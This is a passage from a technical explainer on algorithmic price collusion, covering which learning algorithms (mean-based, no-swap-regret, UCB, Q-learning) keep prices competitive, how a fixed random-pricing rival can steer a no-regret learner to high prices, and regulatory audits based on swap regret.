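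Two domination-avoiding sellers set prices within two grid steps of the competitive price in almost all periods, and within about one step if the grid is fine. In the main logit market that Bichler and colleagues simulated, the competitive price is about 1.47, the monopoly price is about 1.92, and sellers choose among prices 0.05 apart. Prices there can range from 1.40 to 1.55 under the two-step guarantee, but can only be 1.45 or 1.50 under the more exact bounds in the proof.

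The general theorem also covers the lamp market, where a single price dominates all the prices eliminated in each round. Domination-avoiding lamp sellers with prices in whole cents therefore end up charging 0.40.

### Which algorithms qualify

All mean-based algorithms, including fictitious play, are domination-avoiding. Some need to know the number of periods in advance. Those are still domination-avoiding without that knowledge if the seller restarts them in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and discards the old data at each restart.

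Many sellers would run multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time, such as one proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, because they don't know how long they will be selling. With that rate, the algorithm isn't mean-based, because it gives the first quarter of the periods as much weight as the other three quarters together. It can therefore keep favouring a price that did well early on, even if that price's plain average is clearly worse. But a price that has done worse than another in nearly every period also has a lower weighted average. Nisan and Zerah prove that multiplicative weights is domination-avoiding for any rate proportional to $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

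Every algorithm with no swap regret also drops dominated prices. If a seller often charged a price that another price had nearly always beaten, switching to the better price on those occasions would have raised its profit, so its swap regret would be high. External regret does not capture this mistake in the logit example, where replacing 21 with 18 would have raised profit but charging 18 throughout would not.

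Earlier work by Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed that none of these swap-regret algorithms is mean-based. Roughly, a seller with low swap regret must sometimes respond to a change in its rival's behaviour before the long-run averages reflect it. Nisan and Zerah's class therefore includes two kinds of algorithm that earlier proofs had to treat separately.

A seller may also run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each of a finite number of situations, such as weekdays and weekends. A situation can also be the pair of prices the sellers charged in the previous period. If 0.80 has done worse than 0.40 in nearly every period overall, it has also done worse in nearly every period of each common situation, so each copy drops it. A program can therefore remember and react to its rival's prices without being able to keep prices high in this market. This is another reason to doubt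 that banning algorithms from using competitors' prices is the right way to keep their prices competitive.

### Why UCB and Q-learning fail the test

Two identical UCB sellers in the two-price lamp market fail the test almost completely. In every period, each would have earned more by charging 0.40 than by charging 0.80, but they charge 0.80 in a growing share of periods.

UCB does compare average profits, but only over the periods in which the seller charged each price:

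| Price | Average in UCB's records | Average over all periods of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.229 |
| 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.171 |

The two columns rank the prices in opposite order because the sellers always test 0.40 at the same time. Exp3's estimates match the right-hand column on average because it chooses prices at random and reweights profits, even though it gets no more information in each period than UCB does.

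Q-learning with memory fails instead because it counts future profits as well as current ones. A seller that has learned that any price cut leads to a lasting price war may stay at 0.80, although 0.40 would have earned more against the rival's actual price in every period. Memory alone does not cause the failure, since a domination-avoiding algorithm can have it too.

Q-learning sellers can learn to give up profit now to earn more later, but domination-avoiding sellers can't. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait and get two.

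### Limits of the guarantee

The later rounds of elimination require every seller to use a learning rule that drops dominated prices. The first round doesn't, so a single lamp seller with such a rule will learn to charge roughly between 0.30 and 0.60 whatever its rival does. If the rival stays at 0.80, the seller settles at its best reply, 0.533. Prices reach 0.40 only if the rival drops its dominated prices too.

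Nisan and Zerah's theorem doesn't make prices competitive when demand is all-or-nothing, because a high price often ties with a lower one at zero profit, and a tie doesn't count as domination. For example, when the two sellers alternated between 3 and 1, charging 2 would have been better than 3 in the periods when the rival charged 3, but neither price would have made a sale in the other half. Charging 1 would have beaten 3 in those other periods but done worse in the rest. So no single price dominated 3, and the sellers could keep alternating without breaking the rule. The shops that cycled through a list of prices averaging about 0.74 of the monopoly price satisfy the rule in the same way. Mean-based sellers would have dropped 3 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, since both prices have clearly lower average profits than others. Sellers without swap regret also keep prices competitive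 in this market, but showing this takes a separate proof.

In other markets, elimination may stop early whichever algorithm sellers use, because it can never remove a price that sellers charge in some equilibrium. If sellers in that equilibrium choose at random from a wide range of prices, the whole range survives. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* cautions that its theorem may not extend to more complex pricing models.

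The definition compares two prices in each period, which makes noise another problem. If one potential buyer arrives every fifteen minutes, many periods would have no sale at either 0.40 or 0.80, and each tie counts in favour of 0.80. Judged by actual sales, 0.80 might never count as dominated. The definition therefore has to use expected profits, which a shop can only estimate. The theorem for mean-based sellers avoids this problem because noise averages out over many periods.

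All of these results concern the long run, and only the bound of $k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}$ gives a time, which is far too long to be useful. Old data can slow the approach to competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues simulated a logit market in which one seller was alone for the first 50,000 periods before a second entered. The first seller began to cut its price immediately, but prices hadn't fully reached the competitive level 200,000 periods later, which is almost six years if each period lasts fifteen minutes. With Exp3, the probability of charging a low price could become so small during the monopoly phase that the computer in effect treated it as zero.

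A far-sighted lamp seller may not want a domination-avoiding program, because using one means giving up the chance to sustain the monopoly price by punishing price cuts. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, because they expect "sufficiently clever" sellers not to meet the definition and to be able to collude.

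## A no-regret seller facing a rival with a fixed pricing policy

A shop chooses only its own software, so premise 1, that every seller runs an algorithm with the guarantee, can easily fail. Suppose only one of two shops selling identical lamps has an algorithm with low external or swap regret. The other shop can earn far more than under competition by drawing its prices at random from a suitable distribution that it never changes, whatever its rival does. If it picks the distribution that earns it the most, buyers pay about 74 percent of the monopoly price on average, and the shop with the no-regret algorithm profits as well.

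### How random prices lead a learner upwards

As before, one buyer arrives each period and buys from the cheaper shop if its price is at most 1, and the shops have no costs. One shop, the learner, has low external regret. Its rival draws a new price $x$ each period from the equal-revenue distribution, $\Pr(x\ge y)=B/y$ for $B\le y\le 1$. The learner can't predict this draw, whereas in the earlier example both shops charged the same random price.

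The learner again earns $B$ at any price from $B$ to just under 1, but its choice matters a great deal to the rival. If the learner charges $B$, the rival sells nothing. If the learner charges just under 1, the rival makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns

$$\int_B^1 y\cdot\frac{B}{y^2}\,dy = B\ln\frac{1}{B}.$$

The rival can tilt the learner's choice by charging 1 a little more often. If it charges 1 in an extra fraction $\epsilon$ of periods and otherwise draws as before, the learner's average profit at $y$ becomes

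$$(1-\epsilon)B+\epsilon y,$$

which is highest just under 1. Any algorithm with low external regret will eventually charge close to that. So will UCB, because the profits from each price really are independent draws when the rival's distribution never changes.

The table compares some policies the rival could use, assuming a very small tilt where the learner would otherwise be indifferent:

| Rival's policy | Learner's price | Rival's profit | Learner's profit | Average price paid |
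|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | just under 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any price from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Equal-revenue, $B=0.10$ | just under 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Equal-revenue, $B=1/e$ | just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Equal-revenue, $B=0.50$ | just under 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The rival earns the most at $B=1/e$, and no other fixed distribution would earn it more. Suppose the learner earns $\alpha$. No other price can earn the learner more, so the rival's price exceeds $y$ with probability at most $\alpha/y$. Integrating this bound over $y$ and leaving out the learner's sales shows that the rival earns at most $\alpha\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is never more than $1/e$.

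*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* reaches the same figures numerically. With 100 price steps, the rival's best distribution leaves the learner indifferent between all prices from 0.36 to 0.98. If the rival then puts a tiny extra probability on 0.99, the learner's best price becomes 0.98. For up to 200 price steps, both sellers earn close to $1/e$. The paper leaves an exact formula for the grid as an open problem.

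A small tilt works slowly, because a learner that is almost indifferent between prices takes a long time to choose. Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with 100 prices, and the rival sets $\epsilon$ to 0.05. The bound given earlier for that algorithm guarantees that the learner's average price is within 0.10 of the top only after about 740,000 periods, or 21 years. To shorten this time, the rival has to give the learner more of the profit. With $\epsilon$ at 0.20, the guarantee takes 16 months, but the rival earns only about 0.29 and the learner 0.49. These are worst-case times, and real learners could be faster.

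In the original lamp market, where demand is linear, a fixed policy raises prices much less. The learner's best reply depends only on the rival's average price, so the rival gains nothing by randomizing. The rival's best fixed price is 0.457, and the learner replies with 0.419. The rival then earns 0.146, under 2 percent more than the 0.144 it earns under competition, and prices are about 10 percent above the competitive level. The large price increase requires buyers who switch shops over a small price difference.

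### The theorem for any learner and any reasonable rival

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves a much more general result than the example. One seller first deploys a no-regret algorithm, perhaps without knowing that it will have a competitor. A second seller then chooses its own policy for competing against that algorithm. Both can see the probabilities with which the other chose its prices. The theorem has two parts:

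- By charging a uniformly random price in every period, the rival earns at least a fixed share of the monopoly profit, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.
- If the rival earns a fixed share of the monopoly profit with any policy at all, the learner does too.

The second part holds because a rival must often charge high prices to earn much. If it earns $c$ per period, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a share $c/2$ of periods. The learner could have made a profit by always charging about $c/2$, so low external regret means it earned at least that much. Together, the two parts imply high prices whenever the rival does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. This holds whether or not the rival reacts to the learner's prices, and the rival may have found its policy by trial and error.

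The proof guarantees the rival only 6/625 of the monopoly profit, or 0.0096, and the learner only $c^2/8$, which is about 0.00001 when $c = 0.0096$. With 100 price steps, two sellers who both charge 0.02 are in a competitive equilibrium and earn 0.01 each, so the guaranteed profits are no higher than what sellers can earn under competition.

The exact figures are higher than the proven bounds because the proof rounds loosely. The learner's best price against a uniformly random price is 0.50, which gives the rival a profit of 0.125, thirteen times the proven minimum. The argument used earlier to cap average prices then implies that the learner earns at least 0.027. Buyers therefore pay at least about 0.15 on average when the rival earns as much as it would from random pricing. That is well above cost, but the "near monopoly" prices in the paper's abstract require a rival that earns nearly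 as much as it would from the best fixed price distribution.

The paper proves the same two parts for a logit market in which every buyer buys from one of the sellers. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ gets a share $1/(1+e^{\tau(p-q)})$ of the buyers, where $\tau$ measures how sensitive they are to price. The theorem holds for any $\tau$, but it doesn't always mean that prices are above the competitive level. The competitive price is $2/\tau$ when that is below the maximum price of 1, and each seller then earns $1/\tau$. The proof guarantees the rival a profit of 1/128, which is more than the competitive profit only if $\tau$ is above 128. When $\tau$ is 128, a seller that is one cent cheaper than its rival gets 78 percent of the buyers.

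### An equilibrium between two programs

The paper also covers the case where owners choose their software at the same time, instead of the learner moving first. It proves that an algorithm with no swap regret and a suitable fixed distribution of prices are best replies to each other, apart from an average loss per period that shrinks to zero. This holds even if each owner could have chosen any program.

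When a rival's price distribution never changes, no strategy earns the learner more than the best fixed price, and a low-regret algorithm earns nearly as much.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can't earn more in the long run than its "Stackelberg" payoff, which is what it would get by announcing its mixture of actions in advance and letting the other player reply. In the market for identical lamps, the rival's Stackelberg payoff is $1/e$. The rival can earn this with a fixed distribution of prices, and more elaborate policies, including ones with threats, would earn no more.

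A learner with low external regret but high swap regret may not limit its rival in this way. A player facing a mean-based learner can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg payoff by changing its behaviour over time.

### Whether this is collusion

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* presents its equilibrium as an example of high prices without a reward-punishment scheme or a failure to optimize. The rival sets prices at random, regardless of what the learner does, so it can't punish the learner. The learner has low swap regret, which Hartline, Long and Zhang had proposed as the test of non-collusive pricing, and neither seller could gain by switching to a different algorithm.

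The rival's regret in the usual sense, external regret, grows by about 0.61 per period. With the learner at 0.99, a rival that always charged 0.98 would make every sale and earn 0.98 per period, compared with about 0.37 from its random prices. But the rival has no policy regret, because if it had charged 0.98 from the start, the learner would have settled at 0.97 and taken every sale. The rival is therefore failing to optimize only if the comparison ignores the learner's reactions.

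The absence of threats is also not clear-cut. The rival refrains from undercutting only because the learner would respond with a lower price, and Harrington looks for this kind of link between one firm's price today and another's tomorrow. But the learner would cut its price simply because that earned it more. If this counted as a threat, ordinary competitive price cuts would too. The paper therefore seems right that this isn't collusion in Harrington's sense, even though the prospect of a price cut helps keep the price high.

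Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, care less about what causes the high price than about whether a rule could exclude it. They point out that auditing both sellers for swap regret would catch the rival. On this view, the example shows that the swap-regret standard has to apply to both sellers in a two-seller market, but it doesn't discredit the standard.

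### Leading a mean-based seller without external regret

A weaker rule, requiring only low external regret, would also catch this rival, but not every rival. The earlier examples of high prices without external regret needed two contrived programs, such as a pair that followed a shared list of prices. Hartline and colleagues prove that one contrived program can be enough to produce such prices while the other seller runs any mean-based algorithm with no external regret.

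Their example has two sellers without costs who can charge 1, 2 or 3, and buyers whose tastes follow a fixed distribution. In the best correlated equilibrium for the sellers, both always charge 2. The rival instead charges 1 for $T$ periods and then 3 for another $1.1T$. The learner's profit in each phase depends on its own price:

| Learner's price | While the rival charges 1 | While the rival charges 3 |
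|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1.230 |
| 3 | very slightly under 0.385 | 1.155 |

In the first phase the learner settles on a price of 1. When the rival moves to 3, the learner should move to 2, but its records still include the first phase, in which 2 did badly. A price of 3 soon has the best total, because it did almost as well as 1 in the first phase and earns much more than 1 in the second. A price of 2 earns only 0.075 more per period than 3 in the second phase, so it needs $1.13T$ periods to make up the difference. If the first phase lasted a year, the rival's plan would end about twelve days before the learner switched to 2.

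Neither seller would have earned more over the whole period by charging a single fixed price, so neither has external regret. Both have swap regret, because the rival would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and the learner would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3.

Buyers pay only slightly more than in equilibrium, an average of 2.05 instead of 2, because the price is 3 in just over half the periods and 1 in the rest. Each seller earns about 2.4 percent more than in equilibrium. The plan also works only if the second phase lasts between $1.07T$ and $1.13T$. If it were shorter, the rival would have external regret, and if it were longer, the learner would switch to a price of 2. The example proves that low external regret can't define competitive behaviour, even for common algorithms, but a real shop would struggle to carry out the plan.

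The idea comes from work on exploiting learning algorithms. According to Hartline and colleagues, Braverman and co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller can extract the entire surplus of a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm. Deng, Schneider and Sivan extended the analysis to general two-player games. The exploiting player in their example had external regret, which the pricing example removes.

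A no-swap-regret learner resists this kind of exploitation better, but Maiti and colleagues showed that it can't guarantee competitive prices by itself, even against a no-external-regret rival.

### Markets with people and AI agents

The fixed policies in Collina and colleagues' model belong to AI agents that set prices for their owners. The agents could be trained by trial and error or built on language models instructed to maximize long-run profit. All $N$ sellers start with agents whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, at a price that may be as high as 1. One owner then goes back to setting prices by hand, while the other agents keep their strategies. The model treats this owner as having low external regret, an assumption taken from research on auctions.

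If the agents threaten to charge 0 forever after any undercutting, the person will soon trigger the threat and the price should collapse. But the agents can sustain a price of 1 with a milder threat. When the sellers share the market equally, each earns $1/N$, so a punishment that leaves a deviating seller with $1/N$ is severe enough.

The equal-revenue distribution with $B=1/N$ does this. In the paper's equilibrium, each seller has one punisher, which draws its prices from that distribution if the seller undercuts. The other sellers keep their prices at 1, because if they also drew random prices, the lowest would be much lower than a single draw. Tilting the distribution slightly leads the seller that undercut to charge just under 1, and buyers then pay $(1+\ln N)/N$ on average.

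This is also the most they can pay if the person's agent earned no more than an equal share. Since the agents were in equilibrium, switching to manual pricing can't have raised the person's profit above $1/N$. With so little profit and no external regret, the person can't have faced high prices very often.

| Sellers | Highest average price after one switches to manual pricing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
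| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

For two sellers, this is higher than the 0.74 in the earlier example, because the punisher's distribution has to deter undercutting and doesn't maximize the punisher's own profit. Collina and colleagues prove that the price falls at the same rate, up to a constant factor, if the switching seller had at most the median profit.

The price may not fall at all if the seller that switched was the most profitable one. Suppose one agent always charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 and threaten each other with a price war. A person who takes over from the successful agent will keep its price, so buyers will pay the same as before. The paper suggests that regulators might gain more from requiring low regret of less profitable sellers than from concentrating on the most profitable.

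The protection also disappears if the agents can adapt to the person. They could then agree on a new equilibrium in which they all charge 1, punish only each other, and let the person sell just below 1. The price stays close to 1 for any number of sellers, but the agents earn nothing, which makes this equilibrium hard to believe. With four or more sellers, another equilibrium has one agent lead the person with random prices while the rest stay at 1. The agents together then earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, but all of it may go to one of them.

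The laboratory studies that Collina and colleagues cite are inconclusive about prices in mixed markets, where people compete with algorithms. Normann and Sternberg, like Werner, found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, but Schauer and Schnurr found that mixed markets could have lower prices than markets with only people.

### How a rival would find such a policy, and whether it would keep it

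A rival could calculate its best price distribution if it knew the demand curve and that its competitor was a no-regret learner. It could also find a good one by trying each distribution long enough for the learner to adjust, then keeping the most profitable.

Ordinary pricing software doesn't search in this way, because it compares single prices. If both shops use mean-based algorithms with no external regret, their prices end up near cost and they earn almost nothing, although either could earn 0.125 by pricing at random. The theorem about reasonable rivals doesn't predict high prices between two standard algorithms, because it applies only to a rival that does at least as well as random pricing, and these algorithms do worse than that against each other.

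Owners who chose between the two kinds of software would want the opposite of what their competitor had. For $B=1/e$ and a negligible tilt, each shop earns:

| | Rival uses a no-swap-regret algorithm | Rival uses random prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop uses a no-swap-regret algorithm** | about 0 | 0.37 |
| **Shop uses random prices** | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Two owners who choose at the same time might pick the same software by accident. This is less likely if one shop is already using a learning algorithm when the other enters the market, which is the order of moves in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

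The rival's owner would gain only briefly by abandoning random prices to undercut a learner that always charges 0.99. Suppose the rival has used the equal-revenue distribution for a year with $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and then starts charging 0.98 in every period. Over that year, 0.99 would have earned the learner only about 35 more than 0.97. The new price erases this lead in about 36 periods, or nine hours, after which a learner that chooses prices by their total past profit would undercut the rival. An owner who looked at weekly profits would soon go back to the random prices.

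Many economists explain high algorithmic prices by commitment of this kind. Collina and colleagues cite Brown and MacKay, Lamba and Zhuk, and Salcedo, who study algorithms that respond to a competitor's current price and that their owners can't update often. A seller that can commit to any program could also use an open threat. In an example from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the seller that commits first sells at just under 1 for roughly the first half of the time, while the other must charge 1 or face a permanent price war. They then swap roles. Each seller gets about half of the monopoly profit, compared with 37 percent under random prices. A regulator who read the program would find the threat, but the random prices could pass for frequent sales.

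The random-price policy would stop working if a third shop entered and both that shop and the learner had no swap regret, because two such sellers are enough to bring prices down to cost.

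## Testing pricing algorithms for regret, and the law

When two shops sell identical lamps that cost them the same, and neither has any swap regret, prices fall to that cost. A regulator could therefore make low swap regret a legal duty and check it from each seller's own records. The main obstacles are that the check takes a lot of data and that the regulator may not know the seller's costs.

### Swap regret as a legal standard

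American courts look for an agreement between firms, since they don't treat high prices alone as illegal. Learning programs may leave no evidence of one. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Mallesh Pai, who co-authored the UCB simulations, says that without a threat or an agreement it is very hard for a regulator to object that prices "feel wrong".

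Courts also lack a remedy. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how anyone could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. For pricing software, however, an order to keep swap regret low would be close to the one Breyer thought impossible, because swap regret is calculated with rivals' actual prices held fixed.

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose defining competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret. A seller can meet this standard even if its rival does not. If one lamp seller keeps its price at 0.80 and the other charges its best reply, 0.533, only the first seller fails the standard, although both prices are above the competitive level.

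The standard also allows sellers to use private information, even if this makes their prices move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and it isn't collusion if they all charge more then. Swap regret only requires a seller to respond well to whatever information its own price changes reveal.

External regret is too weak a standard when sellers have such information. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example with two sellers whose competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both charge 0.66, but the first seller can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30. No single price would earn the first seller more, because a price low enough for these buyers would earn too little from the others. It has no external regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it has swap regret.

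Hartline, Long and Zhang's proposal allows high prices from a seller that acts as if its costs were higher than they are, or that ignores information that would lead it to charge less. They accept this because courts can't observe what human sellers are thinking either.

### The test step by step

Suppose a seller in the two-price lamp market charges 0.80 with probability 0.95 and 0.40 with probability 0.05, against a rival that stays at 0.80. The regulator knows only that the seller's cost is between 0 and 0.05 per lamp, and sets a target regret of 0.01 per period. The test then goes as follows:

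1. The seller logs each price it charges, the probability it gave to every price, and its sales. Cryptography can show that it really drew its prices with those probabilities.
2. The regulator estimates what each price would have sold. It reweights sales by probability, as Exp3 does with profits, so sales at 0.40 count twenty times. On average, the estimates are 0.60 units at 0.40 and 0.24 units at 0.80.
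3. For each possible cost $c$, it works out what the seller would have gained by replacing each price with the best alternative. Only replacing 0.80 with 0.40 helps here, so the estimated swap regret is
$$0.95\,\big[(0.40-c)\times 0.60-(0.80-c)\times 0.24\big]=0.95\,(0.048-0.36c).$$
4. It chooses the cost that makes this regret smallest. That cost is 0.05, and the regret is 0.0285.
5. It adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller seldom tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target, or 0.02. This seller fails.

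If two competitive sellers each charged 0.40 with probability 0.95 and 0.80 otherwise, each would have a regret of about 0.007, so both would pass the test once the margin was small enough.

The test needs random prices, and UCB doesn't produce them. Hartline, Long and Zhang show how to adapt an algorithm so that the seller charges a uniformly random price in a small share of periods and follows the algorithm in the rest. For algorithms that already have no swap regret, this adds little regret. In the example the share is 10 percent, which costs a competitive lamp seller just under 5 percent of its profit. The random prices might also benefit buyers directly by breaking the synchrony between two identical UCB sellers.

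### How much data the test needs

Let $k$ be the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the target regret, $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability the seller ever gives to a price, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. The proven number of periods is

$$T=2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and a seller whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

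In the lamp example, $k=2$, $\bar p=0.80$, $r=0.01$ and $\underline{\pi}=0.05$. If $\alpha$ is also 0.05, the bound is about 115 million periods, or more than 3,000 years at one period per quarter-hour. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The bound is much larger when there are more prices. With 20 prices up to 1.00 and the same share of random trials, it is about 3 trillion periods.

The estimates themselves become useful far sooner. If one potential buyer arrives each period and the regulator knows that the cost is zero, the seller charging 0.80 has an estimated regret of about 0.046. After a year, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.007, so the regulator would have good evidence against the seller.

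Clearing a competitive seller takes longer because the published test uses such a cautious margin of error. Even a lamp shop with an estimated regret of zero can't pass until the margin falls below 0.02, which takes a quarter of the bound, or about 800 years. A workable rule would need a much tighter margin. In the follow-up paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

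### Prices the seller never charges

That paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, also drops the requirement that a seller sometimes charge every price. Some shops always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, which is no reason to suspect them of collusion. For each price that the seller had no chance of charging in a given period, the refined test makes the assumption least favourable to the seller. Since sales don't rise with price, it assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no lower one, it assumes the largest possible sales. The authors call the result pessimistic regret.

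This assumption makes little difference to a lamp seller that uses 0.39 but never 0.40, since 0.40 would bring in at most a cent more per lamp. But a seller that always charges 0.40 fails the test, even if its rival does the same, because under the assumption it would also have sold 0.36 units at 0.80 and earned 0.288 instead of 0.144. If it could sell at most one lamp per period, it would also have to try prices down to about 0.14 to pass, because the assumed sales at any higher untried price would earn more than its actual profit.

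The refinement therefore helps sellers who skip a few prices, but not those who don't experiment. Hartline and colleagues prove that any more lenient test would sometimes pass sellers whose swap regret doesn't vanish.

Sellers may be unable or unwilling to hand over the probabilities they use to choose prices. If those probabilities change slowly, the regulator can estimate them by counting how often each price appears over a period. Multiplicative weights with a small learning rate changes them slowly, but nobody has yet designed a test to determine from the data whether a seller's probabilities change slowly enough.

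### Costs that make a high price look competitive

If the regulator overestimates the sellers' costs, it will accept prices that are too high. In the full linear lamp market, two sellers with a cost of $c$ each have a competitive price of

$$p=0.40+0.75c.$$

Sellers with zero costs could therefore charge 0.475 and look competitive to a regulator who thought their cost might be 0.10. The oblivious sellers who settled at 0.533 would pass if the regulator assumed a cost of 0.18, and even the monopoly price of 0.80 would pass at an assumed cost of 0.53.

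Software can reach such prices without anyone lying about costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers without memory, with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. After a million periods, they mostly charged 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest-profit equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated swap regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, but only 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.30. If the test's threshold were 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.30 possible.

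US antitrust law treats some practices as illegal "per se", without examining their effects, and judges others under a "rule of reason", which requires examining the whole market. Hartline and colleagues present their audit as a per se rule but suggest a rule-of-reason inquiry to narrow the range of costs. Requiring pricing software to log the cost its owner enters would also help narrow the range, though the owner could enter a false cost.

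### Judging one run instead of the program

The audit measures the regret of the prices a seller actually charged. Suppose a shop tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. The shop passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin toss. Hartline and colleagues show that no test could judge the whole procedure, including the coin toss, from such data alone, because the data contain nothing about the program that didn't run. A pass this year therefore guarantees nothing about next year, so the regulator would have to keep testing.

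A seller can also fail the test through incompetence, because the test doesn't distinguish a shop that colludes at 0.80 from one that charges 0.80 by mistake. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain, and buyers pay the same in both cases. This argument seems to be a better reason to order a shop to change its software than to fine it.

Harrington discussed examining the program itself, either by reading its code or by running it on test inputs. Hartline, Long and Zhang objected that a regulator can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from its code and can test only a tiny share of possible inputs. A program might also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

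*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes another approach, which needs neither code nor sales data. It assumes that a regulator can freeze two pricing programs and observe what each would charge after any recent pair of prices. These responses form a map from each pair of prices to the next. If the programs punish price cuts and then cooperate again, many routes on the map pass through the same low-price state before returning to the high price. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies, three measures of this pattern had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level.

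This method can miss permanent price wars, since no route leads back from them. It would also miss the UCB sellers, because programs that ignore past prices go straight to their usual prices from every point on the map, whether those prices are 0.40 or 0.80. The map helps to find collusion in Harrington's sense, whereas the regret test checks whether the seller could have profited from a price cut it didn't make, whatever the reason.

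### A wrapper around any algorithm

Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed in 2023 that regulators build the standard into the software. The owner may use any pricing algorithm but must run it inside a second program, the "pricing wrapper", which sets the final price. The wrapper takes the algorithm's price as a recommendation and records how well those recommendations and the alternatives have done.

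Suppose a lamp seller's algorithm always recommends a price of 0.80, and the seller's rival also charges 0.80. The wrapper occasionally tries 0.40, which earns 0.24 instead of 0.192, so it starts to override the recommendation. If the recommended price had earned more than the alternatives, the wrapper would have followed the recommendation nearly all the time.

With a wrapper, a competitive shop doesn't have to prove statistically that it has low regret. A wrapper can also work with costs that change from period to period, while the data audit assumes a fixed cost. But the regulator has to make sure that every shop runs the wrapper and hasn't tampered with it, which isn't necessary with the audit. The wrapper's guarantee, too, holds only in the long run.

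Neither proposal allows for good reasons to give up profit now. A new shop may charge less than its best price for a while to win regular customers. A shop with three lamps left may charge more because it expects better-paying buyers next week. Both would show swap regret without colluding. It would be hard to make an exception for future profit, because a seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war is also acting for future profit.

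### Can sellers learn to compete without exchanging information?

Some legislators have tried to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline and colleagues argue that a ban broad enough to include implicit exchange would conflict with competitive learning. They start from the fact that a seller's own price can carry information about its rival's. If the seller earns more than any fixed price would have earned, that information was valuable.

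They call a correlated equilibrium "information-value-free" if no seller gets such a benefit, which means that for each seller

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(p,q)]\le\max_{p'}\mathbb{E}[\pi(p',q)].$$

In terms of regret, each seller has no swap regret and nonnegative external regret. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, including the one where both lamp sellers charge 0.40. Given both players' payoffs, a computer can quickly find an information-value-free equilibrium in any two-player game.

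Hartline and colleagues show that learning algorithms can fail to reach an information-value-free equilibrium. Their theorem concerns a player with no swap regret who faces a "smooth learner", meaning roughly one that moves gradually from a slightly worse action to a better one. Multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and gradient ascent are all smooth, and so are the no-swap-regret algorithms converted from them. For any such pair, there are games in which play stays a fixed distance away from every information-value-free equilibrium, however long the players keep learning.

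A simplified version of their proof has a player with three actions whose payoffs change halfway through:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **Second half** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

To avoid swap regret, the player must choose action 1 throughout the first half, since it can't know that the payoffs will change. If the game lasts $T$ periods, this earns $T/4$. In the second half it can stay with action 1 for at most $T/4$ periods, because after that it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It must then play action 2. In total it earns at least $T/4$, while no fixed action would have earned more than zero. Because the player avoids swap regret, its actions carry information about the state of the game, and it profits from this. The full proof replaces the changing payoffs with a smooth opponent that slowly changes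 its behaviour.

Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators can't ban all implicit exchange of information without also ruling out algorithms that learn to compete. This follows if the ban covers everything a seller can infer from its own profits. But they acknowledge that the games in the proof are worst cases, and ordinary pricing markets can be much simpler. In the lamp market, sellers with no swap regret reach 0.40 without any lasting benefit from information. The theorem also doesn't show that sellers need each other's data or the same software, since its players learn only from their own payoffs.

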